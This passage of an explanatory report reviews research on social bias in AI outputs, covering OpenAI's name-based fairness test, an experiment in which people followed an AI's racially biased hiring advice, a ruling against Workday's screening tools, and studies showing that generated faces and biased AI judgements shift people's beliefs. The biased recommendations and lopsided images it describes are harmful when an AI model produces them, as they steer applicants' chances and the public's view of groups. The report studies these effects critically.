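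Harmful gender stereotypes appeared in fewer than 0.1% of pairs. The rate was highest for open-ended tasks and exceeded 2% when GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote stories. The quality of the answers did not differ significantly by gender or race. Before reinforcement learning, a part of post-training, the models' biases were about 3 to 12 times larger.

These results are reassuring for users, although OpenAI was testing its own products with private data. The language model's judgments matched people's well for gender but less well for race. The test also measures only whether answers change with the user's name. A chatbot that wrote every user the same story about a white man would get a perfect score, so a low rate is compatible with a very strong default.

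### How outputs affect people

A biased recommendation causes allocative harm only if someone acts on it. *BiasLab* (2026) cites an experiment in which people chose job candidates with advice from an AI that favoured some races. They picked the favoured candidates up to 90% of the time, while people without the advice chose candidates from each group equally often. Having a person make the final decision may therefore give little protection against biased advice.

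Courts are now considering whether real applicants have lost jobs this way. According to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that the software company Workday must face claims that its screening tools discriminated against Black, female and older applicants. The ruling does not establish that the tools discriminated.

Representational harm does not require such a decision, because a picture can affect anyone who sees it. *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki, 2024) reports four survey experiments that tested this on US residents. Participants looked at six generated faces, answered questions about each, and then estimated a percentage. Some saw lopsided pictures from Stable Diffusion XL, and others saw pictures from versions the team had tuned for more variety. For each question, a separate group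 of 135 people gave an estimate without seeing any pictures.

| What people estimated | Lopsided pictures | Varied pictures | Estimate after lopsided pictures | Estimate after varied pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White share of a profession, such as chefs | Six white people | One person from each of six races | No significant change | Lower |
| Men's share of a profession, such as accountants | Six men | Three men and three women | Higher | Lower |
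| Share of Middle Eastern men with beards | Six bearded men | Men with varied facial hair | Higher | Lower |
| Share of Middle Eastern women who cover their heads | Six women with head coverings | Three with and three without | Higher | Lower |

Telling people that an artist had made the pictures, rather than an AI, made no significant difference.

The experiments show that a few pictures can shift what people say about a group, at least immediately afterwards, but it is less clear that they change lasting beliefs. Participants had just recorded details like the race or gender of every face, so some may have treated the pictures as a clue to the right answer. Six white faces in a row is also more lopsided than the generator's usual output for "a person", which was 47% white in the team's 10,000 pictures.

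AlDahoul and colleagues describe the lower estimates as a reduction in bias, but a lower estimate can be less accurate. If 80% of a profession were white and people guessed 75%, pictures that lowered the guess to 60% would weaken the stereotype but make the guess less accurate.

Repeated exposure may have a larger effect. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, had people judge whether groups of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Half of the groups were sadder. People initially answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. They then saw the answers of an AI biased towards "more sad", and in the last round they gave that answer 61.4% of the time, even though they judged each new group before seeing the AI's answer. The effect was smaller when the researchers told people the AI's answers came from a human.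 This differs from AlDahoul and colleagues' result, perhaps because people trust an AI's judgment more than a person's but pay little attention to who made a picture.
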